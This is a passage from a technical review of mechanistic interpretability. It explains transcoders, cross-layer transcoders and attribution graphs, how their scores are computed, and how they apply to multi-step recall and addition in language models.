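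They also studied a task that other researchers had analysed neuron by neuron. Given "The war lasted from 1737 to 17", GPT-2 Small tends to continue with a number above 37, and the MLP in layer 10 plays an important part. The transcoder features whose activations varied most over 100 such prompts were active for years in a certain range and promoted the years after it. The strongest fixed links to these features through one attention head came from features for two-digit numbers, although only 100 of the model's 50,000 or so tokens are two-digit numbers. With fewer than 24 units, features reproduced the behaviour better than the same number of neurons did. Adding the 24th feature sharply reduced performance because it promoted all years about equally. Even the complete transcoder did not fully match the original MLP.

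In January 2025, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, looked for the source of some of this error. If a transcoder has 32 active features, its output can respond to small changes in the input along at most 32 independent directions, while a real MLP responds along many more. They added a matrix S that passes the input straight to the output, and called the result a skip transcoder:

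prediction = D TopK(Wx + b) + Sx + c

Here c is a constant vector, and TopK keeps only the k largest activations. To score a feature, one language model wrote an explanation of it, and a model then used the explanation to judge whether highlighted words in new texts would activate it. For Pythia-160M, with about 33,000 features of which 32 were active at once, the results were:

| | SAE | Transcoder | Skip transcoder |
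|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of judgements | 74.6% | 85.4% | 86.4% |
| Increase in prediction loss | 1.10% | 1.23% | 0.73% |

The plain transcoder had much more readable features than the SAE but slightly worse predictions, and the skip transcoder did better on both. On Gemma 2 2B, a larger model from Google, the skip transcoder raised the loss by 0.53%, compared with 1.60% for the SAE. Since S is linear, links that pass through it are the same for every prompt. But S has no labelled features, so part of the gain comes from moving some of the MLP's computation into an uninterpreted matrix. Paulo and colleagues left interpreting S to later work and ran no experiments on circuits.

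### A model with known units

None of these results shows that transcoders find the units the MLP itself uses, because nobody knows what the units of GPT-2 or Gemma are. Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, got around this by training a language model whose units are known from its design. It has five layers and a stream of 256 dimensions, and it learned from TinyStories, a collection of short children's stories written by GPT-4. Each MLP has 8,192 neurons, but a TopK step allows only the eight most active to contribute:

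MLP(x) = V_out TopK(ReLU(V_in x))

The MLP's output is therefore always a sum of at most eight known vectors, one for each active neuron. Because so few neurons can be active at once, each tends to specialise. For example, one responds to loud noises and another to the moral at the end of a story. A language model that read explanations of the neurons could predict their activity with 86.6% accuracy, compared with 60.5% for neurons in an ordinary model with the same prediction loss. Guessing would give 50%.

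Korznikov and colleagues then trained a transcoder and an SAE on the middle layer's MLP. Both had 8,192 features with eight active at once, the same as the MLP. The SAE received the MLP's output and had to rebuild it, while the transcoder had to predict that output from the MLP's input. For each true neuron, the researchers found the learned feature with the closest output vector and recorded the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for perpendicular ones.

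| | SAE | Transcoder |
|---|---|---|
| Error, as a share of the output's variance | 0.038 | 0.010 |
| Similarity to the vectors that neurons write | 0.465 | 0.709 |
| Similarity to the vectors that neurons read | – | 0.564 |

The transcoder's error was 3.8 times lower, and its similarity to the vectors that the neurons write was 52.6% higher. (An SAE trained on outputs has no vectors that correspond to what the neurons read.) The ranking stayed the same with 4 or 16 active features instead of 8, and with two other ways of enforcing sparsity.

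This result is striking because the SAE seemed to have the easier task. Its input was the same vector it had to reconstruct, and that vector was a sparse sum of the kind SAEs assume. The SAE could have learned the true vectors, but it learned others. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that an SAE can reach a low error with directions that are merely convenient for describing the outputs, whereas a transcoder must also capture which inputs lead to which outputs. This is consistent with the earlier argument that activations from one layer don't determine the units of the computation.

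The transcoder's own similarity score of 0.709 is less impressive than the comparison suggests, because it corresponds to an angle of about 45 degrees. The nearest of 8,192 random directions in a space of this size would score roughly 0.24, so the transcoder certainly did better than chance. But its average match to the true vectors was rough, although it had the right number of features, the right sparsity and an error of only 1%. Low error is therefore poor evidence that a transcoder has found the right units, even under ideal conditions.

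The result may not carry over to ordinary models, partly because the model is small and the stories are simple. A more serious concern is that this MLP has the same form as a transcoder, with a wide hidden layer and few active units. Changing the sparsity rule tested part of this objection, but an ordinary MLP is narrower and many of its neurons are active at once. Korznikov and colleagues trained a dense MLP with 1,024 neurons to imitate the sparse one, and a typical neuron in the dense copy mixed together about 150 of the original neurons. If ordinary MLPs are like the copy, a transcoder has to undo that mixing, and the test on the sparse model doesn't show that it can.

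Evidence from ordinary models is mixed. In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many features are close copies of single neurons. In the later layers of most of these models, such copies account for around half or more of all feature activations. When they trained transcoders twice from different random initializations, most of the features that appeared both times were usually copies of neurons, though one training method also produced a large recurring set that matched no neuron. Some of the other features are clearly readable. For common word pairs like "social security", the text that most activated the chosen transcoder feature in Gemma 3 4B contained the pair 76% of the time, while the text that most activated neurons almost never did. But Shabalin and Piotrowski are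 unsure whether the model itself represents such features.

I think the Sparse Transformer test is good evidence for preferring a transcoder to an SAE on MLP outputs when the aim is to understand an MLP. It is much weaker evidence that an ordinary transcoder's features are the model's own units.

### Sparse links and mixtures of transforms

A transcoder is only one way to describe what an MLP does. Suppose an MLP turns "France" into "Paris" when the text requires the country's capital. A transcoder might have a feature that activates when both "France" and "capital" are present and adds "Paris" to the stream. It would then need a separate feature for every other country, such as one for Japan that adds "Tokyo".

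Jacobian SAEs keep the SAEs on both sides of the MLP and try to make the links between them few. Farnik, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Jacobian Sparse Autoencoders*, train both SAEs together with this loss:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + ‖y − ŷ‖² + (λ/k²) · sum of |Jᵢⱼ|

Here x and y are the MLP's input and output, x̂ and ŷ are their reconstructions, and Jᵢⱼ is the strength of the link between an input feature and an output feature, calculated through the real MLP. With 32,000 features on each side, there are about a billion possible links per token. But only k features are active on each side, so with k = 32 at most 1,024 links matter, and training the pair takes about twice as long as training one ordinary SAE. In the capital example, "Paris" in the output would ideally depend on "France" and "capital" in the input and on little else.

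In Pythia models, this greatly reduced the number of strong links with only a slight loss in reconstruction, and the features remained about as readable as before. The links were also much sparser in trained models than in models with random weights, which suggests that the method picks up structure that training produced. Earlier, *Finding sparse linear connections between features in LLMs* had left the SAEs for Pythia-70M unchanged and learned sparse links between them. A large share of the features behaved as if the MLP computed them linearly.

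Farnik and colleagues likewise found that most links are close to linear. When they lowered an input feature's activation by 1, the link strength predicted the size of the change in the output feature almost exactly for 97.7% of pairs. The gradient therefore usually holds for more than tiny changes, but it can still depend on the prompt. For example, as f₁ moves from 0 to 1, the output of the neuron ReLU(f₁ + f₂ − 1) stays at 0 if f₂ is 0 but rises in a straight line if f₂ is 1, so the relationship is linear in both cases but has a different slope. A Jacobian SAE shows which few inputs an output feature depends on in a given text, and finding a general rule still requires comparing texts. The method also handles only one MLP at a time, and Farnik and colleagues found it difficult to interpret the linked pairs properly.

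Mixtures of linear transforms try to capture what the cases of France and Japan have in common. Lindsey, Chen and colleagues, in *Sparse mixtures of linear transforms*, argue that transcoders "shatter" a model's computation into very small pieces. In addition, for example, their transcoders had separate features for individual sums, such as a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9. Their replacement for the MLP is

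f(x) = sum over t of φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) UₜVₜx

The factor φ(eₜ · x − bₜ) determines whether transform t is active and how strongly. The matrix UₜVₜ then acts on the whole input vector, so unlike a transcoder feature, a transform can write in different directions for different inputs. For example, a single transform for capitals could turn "France" into "Paris" and "Japan" into "Tokyo". *Towards Interpretability Without Sacrifice* (2025) proposes a closely related design in which the transforms share some of their parameters.

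On the middle layer of Claude 3.5 Haiku, the smallest mixtures had lower error for a given number of active units than transcoders trained with 1,024 times as much computation. Counting active units favours the mixtures, because each transform is a matrix of rank 32 to 512, while each transcoder feature writes along a single direction. In another model, though, the mixtures also responded to small changes in the input more like the original MLP than the transcoders did. *Secret mixtures of experts inside your LLM* (2025) gives some independent support for the idea that MLPs have this kind of structure. It found that mixtures of small networks, with only a few in use for each input, can approximate the MLP layers of trained language models well.

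The drawback is that a transform is harder to interpret than a feature. We can usually tell when a transform is active, for instance on text in Spanish, but describing what it does requires SAE features on both sides. Lindsey and colleagues had little success with the strengths of individual feature pairs. They had more success tracing which transforms carried the influence between features on a particular prompt. Even then, some transforms were active on words like "is" and had no clear role. In one case, a "France" feature influenced a "Paris" feature through a transform that was itself specific to France.

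## How an attribution graph is built and scored

A transcoder for a single MLP lets a researcher trace how a feature before that MLP contributes to a feature after it. A model's answer depends on many such contributions through every layer, usually starting from several words of the prompt. An attribution graph collects these contributions for one prompt and one next token. Ameisen and colleagues introduced the method in March 2025. One of their examples is the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", which an 18-layer research model completes with the single token "DAG".

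To build the graph, researchers train a single transcoder to replace all of the model's MLPs. They add corrections so that the modified model behaves exactly like the original on the prompt being studied, and they hold the attention patterns fixed. The direct effect of one feature on another is then a product of a few known numbers.

### The cross-layer transcoder

One could train a separate transcoder for each MLP, and many researchers do. Ameisen and colleagues preferred a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), in which a feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can write to the output of that layer's MLP and of every later one. Let x(l) be the stream at the input of the MLP in layer l, and y(l) that MLP's output. The CLT computes

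z(l) = JumpReLU(W(l) x(l))

ŷ(l) = sum over k ≤ l of D(k→l) z(k)

JumpReLU leaves a value unchanged if it is above a threshold and otherwise sets it to zero. Each feature has its own learned threshold. The columns of D(k→l) are the vectors that the features of layer k add to the predicted output of the MLP in layer l, so the prediction for the fifth MLP uses features from all of the first five layers. Each feature has one encoder vector but a different decoder vector for each layer it writes to.

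Training minimises this loss:

loss = sum over l of ‖ŷ(l) − y(l)‖² + λ · sum over l and i of tanh(c · ‖dᵢ(l)‖ · zᵢ(l))

The first part is the reconstruction error at all layers. In the second part, dᵢ(l) is all the decoder vectors of feature i in layer l, joined end to end. Including the length of dᵢ(l) serves the same purpose as fixing the length of the columns in an SAE. The constants λ and c set the strength and shape of the penalty. Since tanh levels off at 1, the penalty barely increases when a strongly active feature becomes more active. This makes the penalty closer to a count of active features than the sum of activations in the SAE loss is.

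The largest CLT for the 18-layer model had 10 million features, of which 88 were active on an average token, and its normalised reconstruction error was about 11.5%. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the largest had 30 million features, with 235 active and an error of 21.7%. A CLT needs many more parameters than per-layer transcoders with the same number of features. The 18-layer model has 17 MLPs, so its CLT has 153 decoder matrices, while per-layer transcoders would have 17.

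The extra decoders are useful because models often strengthen the same information in one layer after another. In many models, residual-stream vectors grow from layer to layer. Layer normalisation divides by the size of the vector, so older information fades unless later layers amplify it. Per-layer transcoders need a new feature at each layer where this amplification happens. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", they produced a path of length seven made up entirely of Copenhagen features, while the CLT represented all of this with features in layer 1.

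For a single prompt, an analogy about capital cities, Ameisen and colleagues report that the paths from prompt to output have an average length of 2.3 in the CLT's graph and 3.7 in the graph from per-layer transcoders. Paths were also shorter with the CLT across a larger set of prompts. Short paths are easier to follow, but if the model does amplify "Copenhagen" in stages, the CLT's graph doesn't show those stages.

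### Matching the model on one prompt

The replacement model is the original model with every MLP's output y(l) replaced by the prediction ŷ(l). Its attention layers work as usual. To test how well it imitates the original, Ameisen and colleagues took random passages from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding books. They kept only the tokens that the original model predicted correctly but with less than 80% confidence. With the largest CLT, the replacement model's top choice matched the original's for about 50% of these tokens.

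The selection removes very predictable tokens, on which the two models would probably agree more often, so the figure for ordinary text may well be higher. The test is also hard because an error in an early layer changes the input to all later layers, and the CLT has to process states unlike those it was trained on. Still, a copy that gives a different answer half the time is a poor guide to why the original gave a particular answer.

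The local replacement model removes the disagreement. For a chosen prompt, the researcher records what the CLT gets wrong at each layer and token position,

r(l) = y(l) − ŷ(l)

and adds this vector back as a constant. In the graph, each of these vectors becomes an error node. Suppose that, along some direction, the real MLP's output is 5 and the CLT predicts 3. The error node adds 2, and the total is 5. If the CLT had predicted −40, the error node would add 45, and the total would still be 5.

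Once the first MLP's output is right, the next layer receives the same state as in the original model, and the same correction works at each later layer up to the output. The local replacement model therefore gives exactly the same probabilities as the original on this prompt. Even a CLT with random weights would match, because the error nodes would supply whatever it got wrong. The agreement follows from how r(l) is defined, so it is not evidence that the model computes its answer through these features.

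Even a CLT that needs no correction might work differently from the model. For example, a transcoder that computes logical AND the way the two-neuron network g does would match the one-neuron network f on all four binary inputs, and every error node would be zero. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which equals a function at one point and can differ from it elsewhere. The corrections also apply to only one prompt, as *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) points out.

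Attention patterns and layer normalisation still prevent simple sums, because both depend on the whole incoming vector. Ameisen and colleagues freeze both. Each head keeps the attention pattern it had on this prompt, and each normalisation step keeps dividing by the same number. Everything between one feature and the next is then linear. Because the attention patterns are fixed, a graph can show what a head moved from one position to another, but not why the head attended there.

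### What an edge measures

The graph has four kinds of nodes: the token embeddings, the active features at each position, the error nodes and the most likely output tokens. *circuit-tracer*, an open-source library for making these graphs, includes enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to a maximum of ten, as Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, explain. An edge measures the direct effect of one node on another, meaning the effect that doesn't pass through any other feature. For a source feature s and a target feature t, it is

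edge from s to t = zₛ × sum over paths p of (eₜ · Mₚdₛ)

Here zₛ is the source's activation, dₛ is the vector the source writes at the layer where the path begins, and eₜ is the target's encoder vector. At each layer, a path can either stay in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or go through an attention head, which multiplies the vector by the head's OV matrix and by the attention weight between the two positions. Mₚ is the product of these steps and the fixed normalisation factors.

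Suppose a target feature has a threshold of 1.0 and three inputs:

| Source | Calculation | Edge |
|---|---|---|
| Feature at the same position | 2.0 × 0.7 | 1.4 |
| Feature at an earlier position | 3.0 × 0.5 × 0.4 | 0.6 |
| Error node | r · e | −0.3 |

The feature at the same position has an activation of 2.0, and everything it writes before the target's layer has a combined dot product of 0.7 with the target's encoder vector. The feature at the earlier position has an activation of 3.0. An attention head gives that position a weight of 0.5, and the vector the feature writes has a dot product of 0.4 with the target's encoder vector after passing through the head's OV matrix. The error node has no activation, so its edge is the dot product of the missing vector with the target's encoder vector.

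The three edges add up to 1.7, which is above the threshold, so the target feature is active with an activation of 1.7. Removing the earlier feature would lower the sum to 1.1 and leave the target active, but removing the feature at the same position would lower it to 0.3 and turn the target off. Ignoring signs, the inputs total 2.3, of which the error node accounts for 0.3, or 13%. This share is unexplained because an error node has no incoming edges, so the graph contains no information about its causes.

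A single backward pass through the frozen model, starting from the target's encoder vector, gives the edges from all earlier nodes at once, without going through the paths one by one. Each target needs its own pass, so the number of passes grows with the number of active features. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* limits the number of passes by tracing back from at most 7,500 features, the ones with the most influence on the output. A graph then takes seconds for a Qwen-3 model with 0.6 billion parameters and a minute or two for one with 14 billion.

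### Replacement and completeness scores

Since every local replacement model matches its original, researchers need another way to tell a good graph from a bad one. Ameisen and colleagues ask how much of the influence on the output runs through features and how much comes from error nodes. They take the absolute value of each edge and divide it by the total for all edges into the same node. In the example above, the three inputs have shares of 61%, 26% and 13%. The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it, and a node's influence on the output is the sum of the strengths of all paths from it to the output. If A is the matrix of shares, these sums are the entries of

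B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

The replacement score is the fraction of influence on the output that can be traced back to the prompt's token embeddings. The rest traces back to error nodes, since every path followed backwards from the output ends at either an embedding or an error node. The completeness score is the average fraction of each node's input that doesn't come from error nodes, with each node weighted by its influence on the output.

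Suppose that the target feature from the example supplies 80% of the input to an output token, and an error node supplies the other 20%. Suppose also that the two source features receive all of their input from token embeddings. The replacement score is then 0.80 × 0.87, or about 0.70. For completeness, the numbers are:

| Node | Weight | Input not from error nodes |
|---|---|---|
| Output token | 1 | 0.80 |
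| Target feature | 0.80 | 0.87 |
| Source at the same position | 0.49 | 1 |
| Source at the earlier position | 0.21 | 1 |

The weighted average is 0.88. Completeness is higher here because it gives partial credit, whereas any influence that begins at an error node counts fully against the replacement score.

Long paths therefore lower the replacement score much more than they lower completeness. If every node receives 90% of its input from other features or embeddings, completeness is 0.90 regardless of path length, but the replacement score is 0.73 for a chain with two features between prompt and output and 0.53 for a chain with five.

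This probably explains much of a well-known result in the 2025 work, where the CLT had a replacement score of 0.61 and the per-layer transcoders only 0.37, although their completeness scores were nearly equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. All four scores are again for one prompt, "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone". Ameisen and colleagues also averaged the scores over 260 prompts from the Pile, and there too the change from per-layer to cross-layer transcoders brought the largest improvement. Adding features also helped, but with diminishing returns.

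Both scores count influence as explained if it passes through features, even if nobody can tell what those features represent. A graph of uninterpretable features could therefore score 1.0. Both scores also treat the frozen attention patterns as given, so failing to explain them doesn't lower a graph's scores.

### Pruning and grouping

Even a short prompt can produce a graph with millions of edges, so researchers remove most of it before trying to read it. Ameisen and colleagues rank the nodes by their influence on the output and keep the top nodes that together account for 80% of the total. They then rank the remaining edges by multiplying each edge's share by the influence of the node it leads to, and keep the top edges that account for 98% of that total. They chose both thresholds by hand.

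This typically reduces the number of nodes about tenfold and the number of edges about 500-fold. To measure what is lost, one can recalculate the completeness score with the removed nodes counted as errors. It falls by about 20%. The trade-off is visible in the graphs for another made-up acronym, "The International Advanced Security Group (IA", where the next token is "SG":

| Share of node influence kept | Nodes | Completeness |
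|---|---|---|
| 95% | 236 | 0.87 |
| 90% | 137 | 0.83 |
| 80% (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 70% | 27 | 0.58 |

For many prompts, the pruned graph still has hundreds of nodes and tens of thousands of edges. Researchers label the features, mostly by hand, and group those that play the same role. In the "DAG" example, three features are active on "Digital", each for different spellings or contexts of the word. Only the initial D matters here, and all three act on the same later features, so Ameisen and colleagues group them into one "supernode". They tried to automate the grouping, but no method covered all the cases they needed.

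The diagram for "DAG" is small enough to understand at a glance. Features for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group" each strengthen features for writing that word's initial in the right place. Those initial-letter features strengthen a feature for outputting "DAG", and other features represent being partway through an acronym that already has its N. The word "National" has almost no effect in the graph, perhaps because it acts mainly on the attention patterns.

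Nobody has scored this diagram. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately don't score such simplified diagrams, because the diagrams leave out parts that are necessary but dull, like a feature in arithmetic prompts that marks the text as a maths problem. A completeness score shown next to a simplified diagram therefore overstates how much the diagram covers. A full graph that scores 0.80 may score about 0.60 after pruning, and the few boxes in the final diagram cover less than that.

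### Newer transcoders and open tools

The scores have since improved slightly on a larger model. In *Cross-Layer TopK* (November 2026), Zhuo, Zhang and colleagues trained CLTs on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model with 8 billion parameters and 36 layers, and looked at how a CLT should decide which features are active. JumpReLU controls their number only indirectly, through the penalty in the loss. Keeping the ten most active features in every layer fixes the number, but some layers are harder to reconstruct than others. With ten features each, layers 15 to 19 had more than 40% of their variance unexplained, while the last layer had under 4%. Zhuo and colleagues therefore kept the 360 strongest features across all layers, ranking each by the size of the vectors it would write. Most of the layers from 10 to 22 then received 12 to 14 features per token, and the last layer received fewer than one on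 average.

They calculated the scores on 100 prompts. In each, the model had to predict the next token correctly but without near-certainty, and the token had to be fairly rare and not already present in the prompt. The averages were:

| How the CLT selects features | Active per token | Variance unexplained | Replacement | Completeness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JumpReLU | 452 | 32.2% | 0.589 | 0.897 |
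| Top 10 in each layer | 360 | 27.6% | 0.577 | 0.894 |
| Top 360 across all layers | 360 | 27.1% | 0.617 | 0.902 |

An error node lowers the completeness score only to the extent that it affects later features or the output. Completeness can reach 0.902 with more than a quarter of the variance missing, which may be because much of the missing vector lies in directions that barely affect either. Some of what is missing could still affect the model's own later MLPs. If the CLT fails to reproduce that effect, the graph has another error node at a later layer, with no edge between the two.

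The JumpReLU version has the worst reconstruction in the table but the second-best replacement score. Zhuo and colleagues attribute this to its larger number of active features, which provide more paths for influence to bypass the error nodes. A higher score can thus come from a less sparse graph, which is harder to read. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) reports a similar mismatch for a different kind of dictionary, where the version with the best scores had a slightly higher reconstruction error than one of the alternatives. Both scores also rose as the test conversations got longer.

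For these reasons, scores are hard to compare unless the model and the prompts are the same. The new replacement score of 0.617 is almost the same as the 0.61 from 2025, but it is an average over 100 prompts on an 8-billion-parameter model, while the older score comes from one prompt on a small research model. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit and colleagues, 2026) reports higher scores, around 0.8 for replacement and 0.95 for completeness, on GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B. Those models are much smaller than Qwen3-8B-Base, so this doesn't show that their CLTs are better. The fair comparison is within the table, where a shared budget raises the replacement score by 0.04 with the same number of active features. This modest gain still leaves nearly 40% of the influence on the output starting from error nodes.

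Draye and colleagues also tried training a CLT to maximise the replacement score directly, but the results were unstable, so CLTs are still usually trained to minimise reconstruction error. Their main contribution is a free library that handles the whole process, from training a CLT to displaying its graphs. They used it to train a CLT with about a million features in total for Llama-3.2-1B, which took 17 hours on one machine with eight H100 processors.

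Researchers can use the *circuit-tracer* library with existing transcoders instead of training their own. Hanna and colleagues tested it on models of up to 14 billion parameters, and small models run on free online hardware. The library's PyPI page now also lists a CLT for OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B and per-layer transcoders for Gemma 3 models of up to 27 billion parameters. Zhuo and colleagues have also released the weights of their CLT. Anyone can make a graph for Gemma-2 2B or Qwen-3 4B on the Neuronpedia website without writing code. In 2026, Neuronpedia added a tool whose graphs also trace attention, which the original method holds fixed.

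## Two tasks examined both ways: two-step recall and addition

Researchers have studied a few simple tasks both by reading states and by tracing circuits, so we can compare the results. Two of these tasks are answering a question that depends on a fact the question leaves out, and adding two numbers.

### The middle step in the states

To complete "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", a model could identify Texas first or rely on a direct association between Dallas and Austin, whose names often occur together. *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024) warns that models can use such associations to answer two-step questions correctly without combining the facts. In one of its examples, the question is which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. A model might answer "the United States"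 simply because the actress is American.

Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?*, looked for the middle step in LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They used 45,595 prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", where the middle step is Stevie Wonder. They applied the logit lens at the end of the phrase "the singer of 'Superstition'" and checked whether Wonder's name scored higher than it did when the prompt named another song. At the best layer, the name of the middle step scored higher with the matching prompt in 71% of cases for the smallest model and 78% for the largest, compared with 50% expected by chance.

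They then nudged the state in the direction that raised the name's score, and checked whether the model's predictions moved closer to those for "The mother of Stevie Wonder is". At the best layer, this happened in 61% to 65% of cases, and larger models did no better. The evidence that the states contained the middle step was therefore stronger than the evidence that the models used it. Results also varied a lot between types of question. For example, both kinds of evidence were strong for questions about the president of the country with a given anthem.

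Other studies examined the order in which the steps appear. *Hopping Too Late* (Biran, Gottesman et al., 2024) found that models identify the middle entity in early layers and take the second step only afterwards, sometimes in layers that may no longer hold the fact it requires. A logit-lens analysis in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (2026) likewise found the middle entity by layer 5 of a trained model, before the second step.

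This order does not hold for longer chains. In *Layer-Order Inversion*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) copied states into a different prompt and looked at what the model generated from them. On four-step questions in Llama 3 8B, the final answer was readable at the last position from layer 4.2 on average, while the first intermediate entity was readable at the subject's position from layer 5.6. They suggest that the model recalls likely answers early and selects among them later. They did not see this reversal on two-step questions.

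*MicroLens* (Zahedi, Zhu and Wu, 2026) examined the Dallas prompt in Gemma-3-4B-it, a 34-layer model. At the "Dallas" position, the Jacobian lens ranked "Texas" highly from layer 6. At the last position, it showed "Texas" at layer 25 and then "Austin". Swapping Texas for California at the "Dallas" position in layer 21 made the model answer "Sacramento" with 89% probability. Across many questions about states and countries, swaps at the city's position could redirect the answer 92–98% of the time. The state or country was also readable at the last position, but the model did not use it there, a difference the lens alone could not have revealed.

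### The Texas step in a circuit

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) presents an attribution graph for the same prompt in Claude 3.5 Haiku (released in October 2024). In the simplified diagram, "Dallas" features strengthen "Texas" features, and features for the word "capital" strengthen features for naming a capital. The "Texas" and capital-naming features both strengthen features for saying "Austin". The graph also has a direct edge from the "Dallas" features to the "Austin" features, so the model seems to use both the two-step route and a shortcut.

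Simply finding "Texas" in the states could not have separated the two. Suppose the score for "Austin" is the sum of two contributions:

score for "Austin" = w₁ × Texas + w₂ × Dallas

Suppose also that both activations are 1 whenever the prompt mentions Dallas. The score is then 4 if w₁ is 3 and w₂ is 1, if w₁ is 1 and w₂ is 3, or if w₁ is 0 and w₂ is 4, in which case the model ignores "Texas". In all three cases, the states contain "Dallas", "Texas" and "Austin". Prompts about Houston don't help to tell the cases apart, because the model may have a separate shortcut for Houston. One has to look at the weights, or change the "Texas" activation while keeping the "Dallas" activation fixed.

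Lindsey and colleagues made that change by suppressing the Texas features in the original prompt and activating the California features, which they had found by running the prompt with "Oakland" in place of "Dallas". The model then answered "Sacramento". Similar swaps worked with places that are not US states, though some required a stronger intervention. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features and made the model name other state capitals. Suppressing the features for naming a capital led to answers that were not capitals.

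Because these tests changed the original model, they are good evidence that Haiku can answer through Texas, but they don't measure how much each route contributes in a normal run. In the example above, writing California at four times the normal strength would produce "Sacramento" even if w₁ were 1 and w₂ were 3. The Gemma swap removed "Texas" and added four times as much "California".

In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found a similar circuit in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct without a transcoder. They traced 257 MLP neurons and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions, which fell into the same kinds of groups as Haiku's features. Changing the activity of each group changed the model's top answer, except for the group representing the word "state". On most of 50 questions about state capitals, adjusting a single neuron in layer 23 made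 the model name the state instead of its capital. The Texas step is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

Both circuits take the attention patterns as given, so they don't explain how the model selects "Dallas" as the position to fetch information from. Zahedi and colleagues saw the effect of this transfer in simpler prompts asking for a country's capital. Editing the country's position stopped working after layer 21 or 22, because later positions already carried the answer. It is also unclear how typical the Haiku example is. Lindsey and colleagues report that they got satisfying insight from their graphs for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they chose their published cases from these successes.

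### Addition as rotation

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, began with the states. They gave GPT-J, Pythia-6.9B and Llama 3.1 8B all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99, which the models answered with 80.5%, 77.2% and 98.0% accuracy. They found that the state for a number a roughly follows a helix, a combination of a straight line and circles:

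state for a ≈ C · [a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T)], with T = 2, 5, 10 and 100

Each of the four periods T has one cosine and one sine. Together with the number itself, these make nine values, which the matrix C places in the residual stream. The circle with period 10 represents the last digit, and the circle with period 2 represents whether the number is even.

To test this description in GPT-J, they took a prompt with a different first number and replaced the state at that number with their approximation of the state for a. They measured how much the correct answer's score rose, at the layer where the effect was largest:

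| Replacement for the state | Rise in score |
|---|---|
| The actual state | 8.34 |
| Helix | 7.21 |
| Principal components | 6.13 |
| Polynomial in a | 3.09 |

Removing the helix from the state also hurt the model's performance about as much as removing the whole state. This is strong evidence that GPT-J uses the helix for addition.

At the last position, the states closely follow the helix for a + b, so Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models use the "clock" algorithm known from small networks. For 36 + 59, the circle with period 10 would rotate by 6/10 of a turn and then by 9/10, for a total of one and a half turns, which ends at the digit 5. In GPT-J, attention heads mostly in layers 9 to 14 bring the two numbers to the last position, the MLPs in layers 14 to 18 build the helix for the sum, and later MLPs turn it into an answer.

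They report, however, that they could not find the step that combines the two angles. This is a serious gap because the models seem to represent numbers in general as helices, so any method of computing a + b could produce the same helix. Finding that helix shows that the model has computed the sum, but not which method it used. *Convergent Evolution* (2026) adds to this concern by finding that models with similar representations of numbers can differ fundamentally in functional structure.

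### Addition as many small rules

Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, concluded that models have no single method for arithmetic. They too studied GPT-J and Pythia-6.9B, along with Llama 3 8B and 70B, on all four arithmetic operations. In Llama 3 8B, a linear probe could recover the answer accurately only at the last position from layer 16 onward, so they looked for the calculation in the MLPs of those layers. About 200 neurons per layer (1.5%) were enough to reproduce most of the model's performance on a given operation.

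Most of these neurons seemed to follow narrow rules. For example, one neuron in layer 24 is active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it raises the scores of numbers in that range. Other neurons respond when a number is even or falls in a certain range. Nikankin and colleagues classified 91% of the important neurons by rules of this kind. Their test was lenient, since a neuron counted as following a rule if the rule matched a little over 60% of the prompts that activated the neuron most.

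The interventions are more convincing. Turning off all neurons of one type lowered accuracy from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points on prompts to which that type's rule applied, and by less on other prompts. At least as many rules applied to the prompts the model got wrong as to those it got right, but together they supported the correct answer slightly less strongly. This makes sense if the model adds up many imperfect hints, none of which determines the answer alone.

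### Two paths in Haiku

In the attribution graph for "calc: 36+59=" in Claude 3.5 Haiku, similar rules form two main paths. One estimates the size of the answer, with features for numbers near 36 and near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other finds the last digit, with a feature for adding a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9 leading to a feature for sums ending in 5. The closest number to 92 that ends in 5 is 95, so the model doesn't need to carry a one as long as its estimate is off by less than 5.

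The feature for 6 + 9 works like one entry in a memorised addition table. A model might need such entries because a feature that adds a contribution from each digit and activates above a threshold can't detect "the sum is 5" directly from the two digits without also responding to some wrong pairs. Suppose such a feature is active for both 1 + 4 and 2 + 3. Together, 1 + 3 and 2 + 4 use the same four contributions, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. Detecting the sum therefore requires an intermediate step, which features for particular pairs can supply.

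Interventions mostly supported the two-path account. When researchers suppressed the features for a final 6, Haiku answered 98, as if it had added 9 and 9. But suppressing the features for a final 9 gave 91 rather than the 92 expected from adding 6 and 6.

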